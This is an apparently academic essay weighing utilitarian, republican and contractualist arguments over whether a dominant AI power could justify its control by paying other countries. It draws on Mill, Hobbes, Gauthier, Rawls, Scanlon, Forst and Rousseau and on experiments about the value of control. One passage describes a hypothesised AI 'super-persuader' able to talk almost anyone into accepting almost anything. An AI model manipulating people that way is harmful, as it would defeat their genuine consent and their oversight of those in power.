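In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to estimate how likely they were to answer certain quiz questions correctly, and how likely a partner was to answer others. Participants then repeatedly chose whether a 20-dollar prize should depend on their own answer or their partner's. If they had followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

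Participants varied a lot around the average. The 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues covers 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware. In the three main versions of the experiment, 69 participants chose consistently enough for the economists to estimate what control was worth to them. On the stricter of two measures, 45 of these gave up nothing for control, 18 paid to keep it, and six paid to avoid it. The 18 who paid to keep it, about a quarter of the 69, each gave up about 3 dollars in expected winnings per choice, which is a lot when the average bet was worth about 8 dollars. Many of the others still bet on themselves when the chances were equal, so most participants liked control when it was free.

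A utilitarian could put the result into the rule. If v is 8 to 15 per cent of the payouts, it is 1.6 to 3 when G is 20, and the highest acceptable chance of abuse falls from 10 per cent to between 8.5 and 9.2 per cent. On these figures, control would hardly affect the decision.

But the quiz doesn't measure domination. The partner was trying to answer a question correctly and couldn't single the participant out for punishment. Other experiments come closer. According to the literature review in *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. The stakes in these experiments are also tiny, and nobody loses control for more than an hour or so. Someone who would give up a dollar to answer her own quiz question might give up half her income to have a government she could vote out, or she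 might not care about voting at all.

The same review describes people who refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do, but accept them if they can adjust the results slightly. A hegemon might therefore make its rule much more acceptable by giving recipients a small say, such as a vote on how to divide their country's payout between health and education. For a utilitarian who cares about how people feel, this would be an easy way to reduce v. A republican would point out that people who felt in control might do less to check the hegemon's power than people who knew they weren't in control.

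### When money makes the offer worse

Political control may matter to people in a way that control over a quiz prize doesn't. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Some rejected any compromise however much their people would gain from it, and Ginges and colleagues say that these participants held the issue as a sacred value. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

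Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In the first, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second, Israel would also pay each Palestinian family 1,000 dollars a year for ten years. In the third, instead of paying, Israel would formally declare that it gave up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

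The money softened opposition among participants who merely had strong preferences, as a utilitarian would expect. Among those who held the issue sacred, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. The pattern was the same when the money came from a third party, as in a deal that offered Israel a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They cut by almost half the odds that one of these students would react with intense anger and disgust, although the students didn't think such a deal was any more likely to work.

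For people like this, v may not be fixed. Suppose v is 10 when a hegemon offers 20, but rises to 70 when it offers 60, because the larger sum feels more like a bribe. The smaller offer would leave people 10 better off and the larger one 10 worse off, before counting any risk of abuse. A hegemon that raised its offer to overcome resistance could therefore increase that resistance.

A utilitarian could reply that the deals were hypothetical and that the participants were living through a violent conflict. The sums were also modest compared with what a hegemon might offer. A billion dollars a year came to about 140 dollars for each Israeli at the time, and a sum that transformed people's lives might have a different effect. Outrage also tends to fade. If the first generation of recipients felt insulted but their grandchildren didn't, a utilitarian would weigh a few decades of anger against centuries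 of prosperity.

It is hard to say how far this applies to states, because governments make such decisions, and their members may be less easily outraged than the public, or may have to act outraged to stay in office. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, interviewed leaders on both sides and surveyed the public to compare their responses. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review, warns that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire, but allows that ordinary calculation may play a large part in competition for power and resources.

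Few people today treat a national AI programme as sacred. But Ginges and colleagues mention that nuclear weapons can become a sacred value, and a government that had spent ten years telling voters that AI was the key to national survival might be unable to sell its programme at any price. An early offer would have a better chance. It might also need symbolic concessions, such as a formal acknowledgement that other countries had an equal right to build the technology and were choosing not to. The hegemon would give up very little by making these concessions, though they would do nothing to limit its power.

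### Mill and the good despot

Utilitarians disagree about rule by a kind superior. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the utilitarian John Stuart Mill attacks the common claim that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. He imagines a ruler of almost superhuman ability who manages all the affairs of a passive people, and asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

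Mill thinks that people with no say in public decisions have little reason to think about them, and that they will gradually stop caring about anything beyond their private comforts. He counts this as a loss of welfare, because he thinks using one's higher faculties is a large part of being happy, so people who lose the habit live worse lives even if they feel content. His objection therefore fits the rule, and it applies even if the despot never abuses anyone. If passivity made recipients worse off by 12, G would fall from 20 to 8, and with L at 200 the bargain would be worth accepting only if the chance of abuse was below 4 per cent.

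Mill also thinks that good despotism makes bad despotism more likely. He says the mild rule of the emperor Augustus prepared the Romans for his cruel successor Tiberius, because two generations of comfortable submission had left them without the spirit to rebel. If he is right, p and G are connected, because the more comfortable the payouts make people, the less able they are to resist when the hegemon changes.

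A defender of the bargain might answer that the hegemon could let people debate freely and run their own local affairs. Mill considers a despot who does this and argues that such freedom would produce a public opinion that sooner or later opposed him. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or live with a hostile public. This dilemma would trouble a hegemon less than a king, because with enough machines it could ignore foreigners' complaints indefinitely.

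Mill's argument depends on a prediction about character, which may be wrong. Plenty of people who live on pensions or investments are active in politics, charity and the arts, and a reliable income could give far more people time for these things. But pensioners usually live among people who have important decisions to make, and they can vote on their own pensions. It is less clear what would happen if nobody in a country had any important decisions left to make.

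Mill didn't extend the argument to everyone. In *On Liberty* (1859) he accepted despotism over peoples he considered "barbarians", if the aim was to improve them. He also spent most of his career working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A hegemon could use the same exception. If its AI made everyone else's judgement look childish, the hegemon might decide that nobody else was yet mature enough to govern themselves.

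### Non-domination as a goal

Like the utilitarians, Pettit is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges institutions by their results. The result that matters to him is freedom from domination rather than welfare. In his 1997 book, he treats non-domination as a goal for institutions to promote and rejects treating it as a constraint they must never violate.

A consequentialist can accept some domination to prevent more of it. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 60 are at the mercy of a moneylender or landlord, a severe form of domination with a weight of 5 per person. A hegemon's payout would free 50 of them from it, but would place all 100 villagers under a milder power with a weight of 2. Total domination would fall from 300 to 250, so someone who only wanted to minimise it would have to accept the payout. If the hegemon's power had a weight of 3, the total would rise to 350, and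 they would have to refuse.

A republican of this kind accepts some trade-offs but objects to trading freedom for comfort, so the size of a payout matters to her only if it protects people from other masters. She would also accept a bargain more readily if a hegemon was likely to emerge anyway. For example, refusing might leave a 50 per cent chance of an unchecked hegemon, while the agreement guaranteed one whose power was 60 per cent less severe because judges and foreign vetoes restrained it. If an unchecked hegemon counts as 1, the agreement would produce less expected domination, at 0.4 against 0.5.

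If republicans aimed only to minimise domination, they would have to prefer extinction to even the mildest hegemon, since nobody dominates the dead, and that can't be right. Their view is much more sensible if the aim is to promote freedom from domination as a good that living people enjoy, because extinction would then destroy all of it. Republicans who adopt this version can count dK as a benefit of ending the race, much as utilitarians do. They may well still refuse the bargain, but they would have to argue that lasting power over everyone in the world is worse than the extra risk.

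### Estimating the chance of abuse

The rule is only as useful as the estimate of p, and nobody has a good way of making one. No state or company has ever held the kind of power that the bargain would create. Many kings, empires and dictators of the past treated people terribly, but all past rulers depended on their subjects in ways that a hegemon might not. If that dependence restrained them, history makes p look lower than it would be under a hegemon. On the other hand, many rulers abused people to take their land or labour, and a hegemon with abundant wealth might have less reason to.

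Small differences in the yearly risk also add up. If a hegemon has a 1 per cent chance of turning abusive each year, the chance that it does so is 39 per cent within 50 years and 63 per cent within a century. To keep the risk below 10 per cent over a century, the yearly chance has to be about 0.1 per cent or less. The payouts would also add up over the century, but so would the harm from abuse if the abuse were permanent.

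Ordinary experience can't settle whether a hegemon's yearly chance of turning abusive is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, it would still have a 37 per cent chance of behaving well for a hundred years. By then its citizens and recipients would probably be convinced of its goodness, yet they would face the same danger in the following century. Governments can usually change course when a policy fails, but here people might learn that the chance had been too high only after they had lost the power to do anything about it.

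Economists have a standard argument for caution about irreversible decisions. Suppose the chance of abuse is either 2 or 14 per cent, and both seem equally likely. The average is 8 per cent, so with G at 20 and L at 200 the bargain looks worth accepting, with an expected gain of 4. Now suppose people could find out which figure is right by waiting a few years. They would accept if it was 2 per cent, gaining 16, and refuse if it was 14 per cent, gaining nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, twice as much as accepting at once. People should then wait unless the delay loses them more than 4, and it might lose them much more if the race continued in the meantime. They would also need a way to learn the true figure, such as access for foreign inspectors, or a trial period in which the hegemon couldn't yet act without others' help.

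Relying on recipients' own judgement after the bargain would be no safer. Bostrom and colleagues consider a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost anything. They suggest that consent might then count only if a person had access to a qualified AI adviser of her own. If a hegemon had a super-persuader, surveys showing that recipients were happy with the arrangement would be weak evidence, even for a utilitarian who thinks only preference satisfaction matters.

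This gives utilitarians a reason to want checks on the hegemon, even if they care nothing for non-domination. Suppose an unchecked hegemon offers a G of 20, with a 12 per cent chance of abuse, L at 200 and v at 10. The bargain's net value is minus 14. If giving other countries a veto over major decisions lowers G by 4 but cuts the chance of abuse to 3 per cent and halves v, the net value rises to plus 5. Utilitarians have often defended constitutional government on similar grounds, as insurance against bad rulers, since nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

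The veto could also make the world more dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues argue that some future technologies might be so destructive that somebody would have to act quickly and forcefully to contain them, and that one way to prepare would be to let a single actor gain a decisive advantage. If disputes among the veto-holders raised the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the expected loss with K at 1,000 would be 10, and the bargain's net value would be minus 5. A utilitarian would therefore need to know how a particular veto worked, who held it and how fast they could decide before judging whether it was worth having.

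## How do contractualists reply?

Contractualists care whether each person affected could accept a payout's terms, however much welfare the payout produces overall. Some, often called contractarians, ask whether people would accept the terms out of self-interest. Others ask whether people could justify the terms to one another as equals. The two groups judge a dominant power's offer quite differently.

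### A bargain struck before anyone has won

The simplest contractualist defence of a payout is that the loser agreed to it when either side could still have won. In the earlier example, two evenly matched rivals compete for 100 and agree that the winner will pay the loser 30. Each expects 50 with or without the agreement, but the agreement raises the worst case from 0 to 30.

Neither rival could have slanted these terms in its own favor, because neither knew whether it would pay or be paid. If the loser complains later, the winner can answer that it ran the same risk of becoming dependent. A cautious rival would have been glad to sign, and one that cared only about expected gains would have lost nothing by signing.

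But equal odds don't make every stake acceptable. If two friends tossed a fair coin to decide which would become the other's slave, few people would say the loser had no complaint.

The example also leaves out control. Suppose that living under the winner's unchecked power makes the loser worse off by 40, while holding that power is worth 10 to the winner. With a payout of 30, the winner ends up with 80 and the loser with −10, so each expects 35 beforehand. If they also agree to share control, the winner ends up with 70 and the loser with 30, so each expects 50. Rivals who didn't know who would win would therefore choose to share control as well as money, unless the winner gained more from the power than the loser lost, or sharing it made the project more dangerous.

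The defence weakens as the odds become less equal. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 80 with no agreement. If the winner must pay 30, this rival expects only 62 (80 per cent of 70 plus 20 per cent of 30). The agreement shifts 18 from this rival to its opponent, so it would need some other reason to sign, such as a safer race.

A country like Paraguay knows it has no realistic chance of winning. The two leading rivals could agree that the winner will pay the loser 30 and everyone else nothing. Because neither knows who will win, this deal protects both of them, and their uncertainty gives them no reason to provide for other countries. Paraguay gets only what it can bargain for or what the rivals choose to give, and nobody can justify this to Paraguay by saying that it once had the same chance as the hegemon.

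### Hobbes: obedience in exchange for protection

An agreement between rivals also needs someone to enforce it. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

*Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* applies this to agreements in which each side has to trust the other to perform later. Hobbes argues that where no common power stands over both sides, any reasonable suspicion that arises after the signing makes such an agreement void, because whoever performs first puts himself in his enemy's hands. In an AI race the loser performs first, by giving up its own programme, and then waits to be paid. Hobbes also distinguishes contracts from gifts. Someone who only says that he will give something tomorrow owes nothing. A hegemon that announced a payout out of generosity after winning would therefore owe nothing, while a rival that had stayed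 out of the race in return for a promised payment would have earned it.

Hobbes thinks a promise made out of fear still binds. A weaker prince who makes such a promise in a bad peace with a stronger one must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. On this view, a country that took a poor deal under threat would also have to honour it, though it might be released if the hegemon later massed drones on its border.

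*Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, another chapter of the book, extends the argument to conquest. People set up a ruler by agreement because they fear one another, and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear made promises void, nobody would owe obedience to any government. The conqueror's right comes from the promise, not from his victory. A captive in chains has promised nothing and may justly kill his captor, but once he has promised to serve and the victor has trusted him to move about freely, he has to obey.

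Hobbes also thought the republican idea of freedom was mistaken. He held that a person is free if no external obstacle stops him from doing what he wants and is able to do. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he observes that Lucca had LIBERTAS written on its turrets, but that nobody could infer from this that a man had more liberty there than under the sultan in Constantinople. The republican James Harrington answered a few years later that a citizen of Lucca held his life and property under laws he shared in making, whereas even the sultan's greatest officers held theirs at the sultan's pleasure. Hobbes and Harrington might have agreed about how often each government interfered, but they disagreed about whether anything else mattered to freedom.

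This bargain gives subjects little protection. In *Leviathan* the subjects make their agreement with one another and the ruler promises them nothing, so he can't break his word to them and they can't accuse him of wronging them. If a whole population submitted to a hegemon on these terms, it would have no right to next year's payout. It would keep some rights that Hobbes thinks nobody can give up. Subjects may refuse an order to go without food, air or medicine, and they owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them. If the hegemon stopped their income, people could justly resist once they were starving, but by then resistance would probably be hopeless.

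All of this depends on the alternative being worse. For Hobbes, the alternative was a war of everyone against everyone. He thought states also lived in a kind of permanent war, with cannons pointed at their neighbours, but he didn't conclude that they must all submit to one ruler, because an armed state can still protect its subjects' ordinary work. If an AI race threatened everybody's survival, that reason for leaving states independent would be much weaker.

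Hobbes argues in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a greater power that can do the limiting, and that this greater power will then be unlimited. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes that a world court or a well-designed AI will keep a hegemon in check. But courts, parliaments and voters can restrain each other without any of them being supreme. Hobbes thought that states could not last on that basis, but constitutional states have done so for centuries.

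A Hobbesian can therefore defend the hegemon's bargain, even if it was made under threat. But the defence doesn't depend on the payout, since it would work just as well for a hegemon that kept the peace and paid nobody.

### Gauthier: was the starting point coerced?

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier shared Hobbes's starting point in self-interest but rejected his view of threats. *Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog commentary on Gauthier's book of the same name, quotes a passage in which he imagines someone seizing the products of his labour and then proposing a deal. "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply", Gauthier says, so such a bargain lasts only as long as the robber can enforce it.

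Gauthier (1986) concludes that bargaining must start from a position that nobody has reached by making others worse off for their own benefit. He calls this requirement the proviso, and takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever people would have if they did not cooperate, since that would include the results of theft and violence. He also rejects John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the threat point, where each side does the other whatever harm helps it in bargaining.

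What each side gets depends heavily on its starting point. For example, if a hegemon can produce 100 on its own and a smaller country 50, and together they could produce 180, the gain from cooperating is 30. Gauthier's rule for dividing gains splits this equally in a case this simple, which leaves the country with 65 and the hegemon with 115.

If the hegemon sabotages the country's power grid before the talks, the country can produce only 10 alone, and the gain from cooperating appears to be 70. Splitting this gain equally gives the country 45 and the hegemon 135. The country is 35 better off than if it refused, so the hegemon can describe the deal as generous, but the country is still 5 worse off than if the hegemon had left it alone. Lehning makes the general point in *Right Constraints?* that unfairness in the starting position carries over into the outcome.

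Gauthier would look at how the hegemon won. A company that built better models has not breached the proviso just by growing rich, even if foreign firms lost customers to it, because competing for customers is not the same as worsening those firms' position by force or fraud. Hacking a rival's laboratories or bombing its data centres would breach it. The proviso does allow someone to worsen another's situation if that is the only way to avoid worsening their own, and a hegemon could claim this exception. States in a race would probably all claim it, and some might be right.

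Countries that never entered the race may have a better claim to a payout than defeated rivals. If the racers exposed the whole world to serious danger to get ahead, they gained by making bystanders less safe. On Gauthier's terms, a payout to Paraguay might then be closer to a debt than a gift.

Gauthier's theory has two weaknesses when the other party is a hegemon. His argument from compliance holds only if the stronger side needs the weaker side's willing cooperation, and a hegemon with enough machines would not need it. He also accepted that people who can contribute nothing to cooperation may fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, and AI could put most of humanity in that position.

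The other weakness is that Gauthier cares how the hegemon got its power but says little about what it is like to live under it. On his view, if the hegemon gained its power without wrongdoing and the division was fair, the recipients have no further complaint about being at its mercy. As Lehning points out, Gauthier treats people's rights as the basis of the agreement, not as something the agreement creates. Someone who thought people had a right not to be dominated could add it to the starting position, but would need an argument for that right from outside the theory.

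### Rawls: does liberty come before money?

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power altogether. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or values. This extends the ignorance of two equal rivals to everyone, so people with no chance of winning also have a say. Their agreement is imaginary, though, and its force comes from the fairness of the situation rather than from actual consent.

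Rawls thinks that these people would first secure equal basic liberties for everybody, including the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience, and only then regulate economic inequalities. They would not trade these liberties for economic gains. If one arrangement offered citizens an income of 60 without the vote and another offered 20 with it, they would choose the second, even if the first offered 600. Rawls allows an exception for societies too poor for people to make real use of their liberties. A farmer who depends on a moneylender may live in such a society, but a population that a hegemon had already made rich would not.

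This argument against payouts that leave people without control is less decisive than it looks, because Rawls proposed the ranking for the institutions of a single society. The ranking bars a government from buying its own citizens' votes, but it doesn't settle whether a foreign power may buy a country's independence.

Rawls dealt with relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where the parties behind the veil represent whole peoples and don't know how large, populous or strong their own people is. The first principle he expects them to choose is that peoples are free and independent, and that other peoples must respect this. He doesn't explicitly rank independence above wealth, as he does with liberties at home, but he thinks that a people wants recognition as an equal and would refuse any principle that let other peoples' gains outweigh its own hardships. He also rejects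 a world government, because he expects it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war.

Rawls also accepts a duty to help societies that are too poor or badly organised to sustain decent institutions, but he thinks the help should end once they can manage their own affairs. In one example, two countries begin equally rich and of the same size. One industrialises while the other prefers a slower life, and after some decades the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls sees no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second. So he would condemn a hegemon's power over other peoples, but he would not require it to pay a permanent income to those that can manage their own affairs. He thought aid should help societies run themselves, and a payout that made a country steadily less able to do so would come close to doing the opposite.

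His protection covers liberal peoples and those he calls "decent", which respect basic human rights and consult their members. Aggressive or seriously oppressive states can't claim independence in the same way, so his theory would give people ruled by a brutal general human rights but little protection against outsiders who controlled the general.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who both built on Rawls's earlier book, thought he should have put all the world's people behind a single veil of ignorance. If they are right, the ranking of liberty over income applies to everyone a hegemon in effect governs, and a payout without political rights fails for the same reason it would at home. Their version rules out the payout more firmly than Rawls's own, but it relies on the disputed claim that the world is enough like a single society for the same principles to hold.

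### Scanlon: who could reasonably reject the terms?

Ranking liberty over money helps little when the alternative is a race that could kill everybody. T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism at least lets us weigh the two options. According to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how much it burdens her and on how much the alternatives would burden others.

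Scanlon compares these burdens one person at a time and doesn't add them together. In his example, heavy equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving him there. Likewise, a hegemon couldn't defend its power over one population by adding up small rises in income across all the others.

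The recipient's complaint is that she will live permanently at the mercy of people she can't check or contradict. Scanlon doesn't require a complaint to be about welfare, so she can make this one even if she is comfortable. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) he objects to the control that inequality gives some people over others' lives, and he treats inferior status as a separate objection, much as Kolodny does. But he also asks what people in her situation generally have reason to want, so she wouldn't get a veto just because she would rather starve than lose her independence.

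People whom a continued race would endanger have the opposing complaint. Death is a heavier burden than comfortable dependence, so if everyone who would be killed could object at full strength, their complaints would easily outweigh those against the payout. In his 1998 book, Scanlon counted burdens at full strength, however unlikely anyone was to bear them. Other contractualists, including Johann Frick, think a complaint should be weaker when the risk is lower. If ending the race saved each person from a 2 per cent chance of death, one of the utilitarian's figures, they would weigh that chance against the certainty of dependence. People have taken larger risks than that to win their country's independence, so the answer is much less obvious.

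Most recipients would have both complaints. A woman in Nairobi would be in as much danger from the race as anybody, and she might sensibly prefer the payout. That doesn't oblige her to accept the hegemon's terms, because she can also compare them with a third arrangement, in which the race ends, the payouts are made and the recipients share control.

The hegemon's people could object that sharing control would reduce their freedom of action, and perhaps their wealth. These are real burdens, but part of what they would lose is the ability to do as they like with everyone else, and wanting to keep that ability is a poor reason to refuse. Her complaint against a payout alone therefore seems stronger than theirs against sharing control.

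The comparison can turn out the other way if sharing control would bring the danger back, for example because one partner would leak the model to a state that wanted to restart the race. The people endangered, including the woman in Nairobi, could then reasonably reject the third arrangement. On Scanlon's view, the hegemon must therefore prove that its monopoly is necessary for safety and give it up when that stops being true, though the view doesn't specify who should judge the proof.

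### Forst: who gets to judge?

Rainer Forst, a philosopher at Frankfurt, builds his theory around that question. In *The Right to Justification* (2012) he argues that everyone subject to a rule has a basic right to reasons for it that they could not reasonably reject. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a right they deny to others, and general, so that the objections of everyone affected count.

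In later essays Forst makes this a theory of non-domination. On his view, people are dominated when others rule them without adequate justification and without institutions through which they can demand it. Pettit thinks the wrong lies in the loss of secure choices, while Forst thinks it lies in the insult of being treated as someone to whom no reasons are owed, however many options the person has.

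He also complains that philosophers often imagine justice as a mother cutting a cake for her children. They ask how big each slice should be but forget to ask how she came to be the one cutting it. A payout fits this picture. If the hegemon alone decided who got what, Forst would say it had not begun to treat the recipients justly, even if their shares were large and equal.

A hegemon could not satisfy him by publishing excellent reasons, or even by having its AI write to every recipient and answer every objection, because it would still judge whether its own answers were good enough. He wants people to be able to contest a decision before a body that can change it. His view may well allow one project to control advanced AI, if everyone could accept the danger of several projects as a reason, but only under institutions that let the people affected reopen the decision.

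Forst's version therefore makes the republican complaint a condition of any fair contract, which leaves the hegemon without a separate contractualist defence. Someone who doubts that power is wrong when nobody abuses it will find little here to change their mind, because the theory starts from the right they would question. It also offers little guidance for emergencies. If the institutions would take ten years to build and the race would be over in two, Forst can say that the hegemon's rule is unjustified in the meantime, but not what the people facing the race should do.

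### Can people sign away the power to renegotiate?

A hegemon might answer all of these theories by holding a vote. If nine in ten recipients knowingly chose the payout, it could argue that philosophers have no business telling them they couldn't accept it. The old argument about slavery contracts tests this reply, because the problem there is also an agreement that ends the power to make further agreements.

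Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), attacks the idea that a people could sell itself to a king as a man might sell himself to a master. A slave at least sells himself for his subsistence, he writes, but a king lives off his subjects, so they would be selling themselves for nothing. This argument does not apply to an AI hegemon, since it would support the people who submitted to it.

Rousseau's deeper arguments don't depend on who feeds whom. If a master may demand everything from his slave, the slave has no rights against him, including a right to whatever he was promised in return. So someone who gives up everything can't be compensated for it. Rousseau compares this to an agreement in which one side says "you will keep it as long as I like". The argument applies only to complete submission, not to every payout. A country that accepted money in return for one promise, such as not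 building its own AI, would keep its other rights, though the right it gave up might matter more than most of them.

Mill reached the same conclusion about slavery from a different premise. In *Applications*, the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that society should respect a person's choices because her choosing something is evidence that it is good for her, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices. From then on, his staying is not evidence that he wants to stay, because he couldn't leave. Mill adds that people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money.

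Applied to a payout, this suggests that the hegemon's promise of money can reasonably be permanent, but that the recipients should be able to withdraw from whatever kind of obedience they promise in return. The hegemon would object that a country could then collect payments for twenty years and use them to start a new AI race.

Mill's own reasoning partly answers that protest. He thinks people should be free to release themselves from a commitment only where nobody else is concerned, and he gives weight to the interests of third parties and of those who have relied on a promise. A dangerous AI project concerns everybody, so a ban on such projects might last indefinitely if it also covered the hegemon. The same reasoning would not justify an indefinite promise to support the hegemon's foreign policy.

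Mill applied a similar view to international law and thought that states should make treaties only for a term of years. He was writing in 1870, after Russia had renounced the part of the 1856 peace treaty that barred its warships from the Black Sea. That November, The Spectator, a London weekly, replied that if Russia could cancel any treaty it found inconvenient, so could everyone else, and no peace agreement would be worth anything.

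The governments that met in London the following year declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the others, and then agreed to let Russia have its fleet back. A payout treaty could work the same way, with promises that hold until the parties agree to change them. But Russia got its new terms partly because Prussia had just defeated France, one of the powers behind the old ones. Recipients without such an opening could do little more than ask a hegemon for new terms.

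### People who never agreed

Even a bargain that everyone signed freely would soon govern people who hadn't signed it. If a country accepted a payout in 2040, nearly all the adults who had voted for it would be dead by 2110.

*Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, argues that a child owes obedience to whoever keeps it alive, because every person "is supposed to promise obedience" to someone with the power to save or destroy them. The chapter extends the same right to the child's children. By this argument, a hegemon that fed each new generation would gain its obedience. But the argument is too broad, because it would also bind the great-grandchildren of kidnapped slaves to the family that fed them.

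Rousseau replies that a father may set terms for his children's upkeep while they are small, but has no right to give away their liberty. For him, an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. He also argues that a people has no authority to submit to another sovereign, because submitting would destroy the agreement that made it a people.

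The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because countries have merged voluntarily and few of their citizens think the mergers were void. The first is much more persuasive, but it is also demanding, because being in a position to reject an arrangement takes more than the right to vote on it. A country could hold a vote on its payout every 25 years, but if it could no longer manage without the hegemon's systems, voters would renew the deal whatever they thought of it. To pass Rousseau's test, the country would have to keep enough skills, savings and alternative suppliers to manage if voters rejected the deal. Marshall Islanders and Micronesians, who still have the right to end their Compacts, come closer to passing it.

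Some people alive at the signing wouldn't agree to it either. In *Leviathan*, those who vote against a sovereign have to accept him once the majority has chosen. Rousseau asks how a hundred people who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. Ordinary majority decisions are easier to defend because the losing side may win a later vote, which it can't do if the first vote hands over power for good. If a dictator signs, he is the only person who has agreed.

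The versions of contractualism reach these verdicts on a payout that comes without control sharing:

| Version | Verdict | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement | Defends it between equal rivals | Neither knows who will win, and neither puts much value on independence |
| Hobbes | Defends it | The hegemon protects people, and the alternative is war |
| Gauthier | Defends it if the hegemon won fairly | Nobody gained their starting position by making others worse off |
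| Rawls | Condemns the hegemon's power, whether or not it pays | The recipients are a liberal or decent people |
| Scanlon | Defends it only as a safety measure | Sharing control would put people back in serious danger |
| Forst | Condemns it | Nobody gives the recipients institutions that can overturn the hegemon's decisions |
| Rousseau and Mill, on consent | Condemn it if it is irrevocable | The recipients can't later refuse it and still live tolerably |

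A hegemon can meet some of these conditions only before it wins. Once one of two equal rivals has won, nobody can restore their ignorance of which would win. A hegemon that sabotaged its competitors can compensate them but can't make its victory fair. The conditions set by Scanlon, Forst, Rousseau and Mill must hold for as long as the arrangement lasts, so a vote or a treaty at the start would not be enough.
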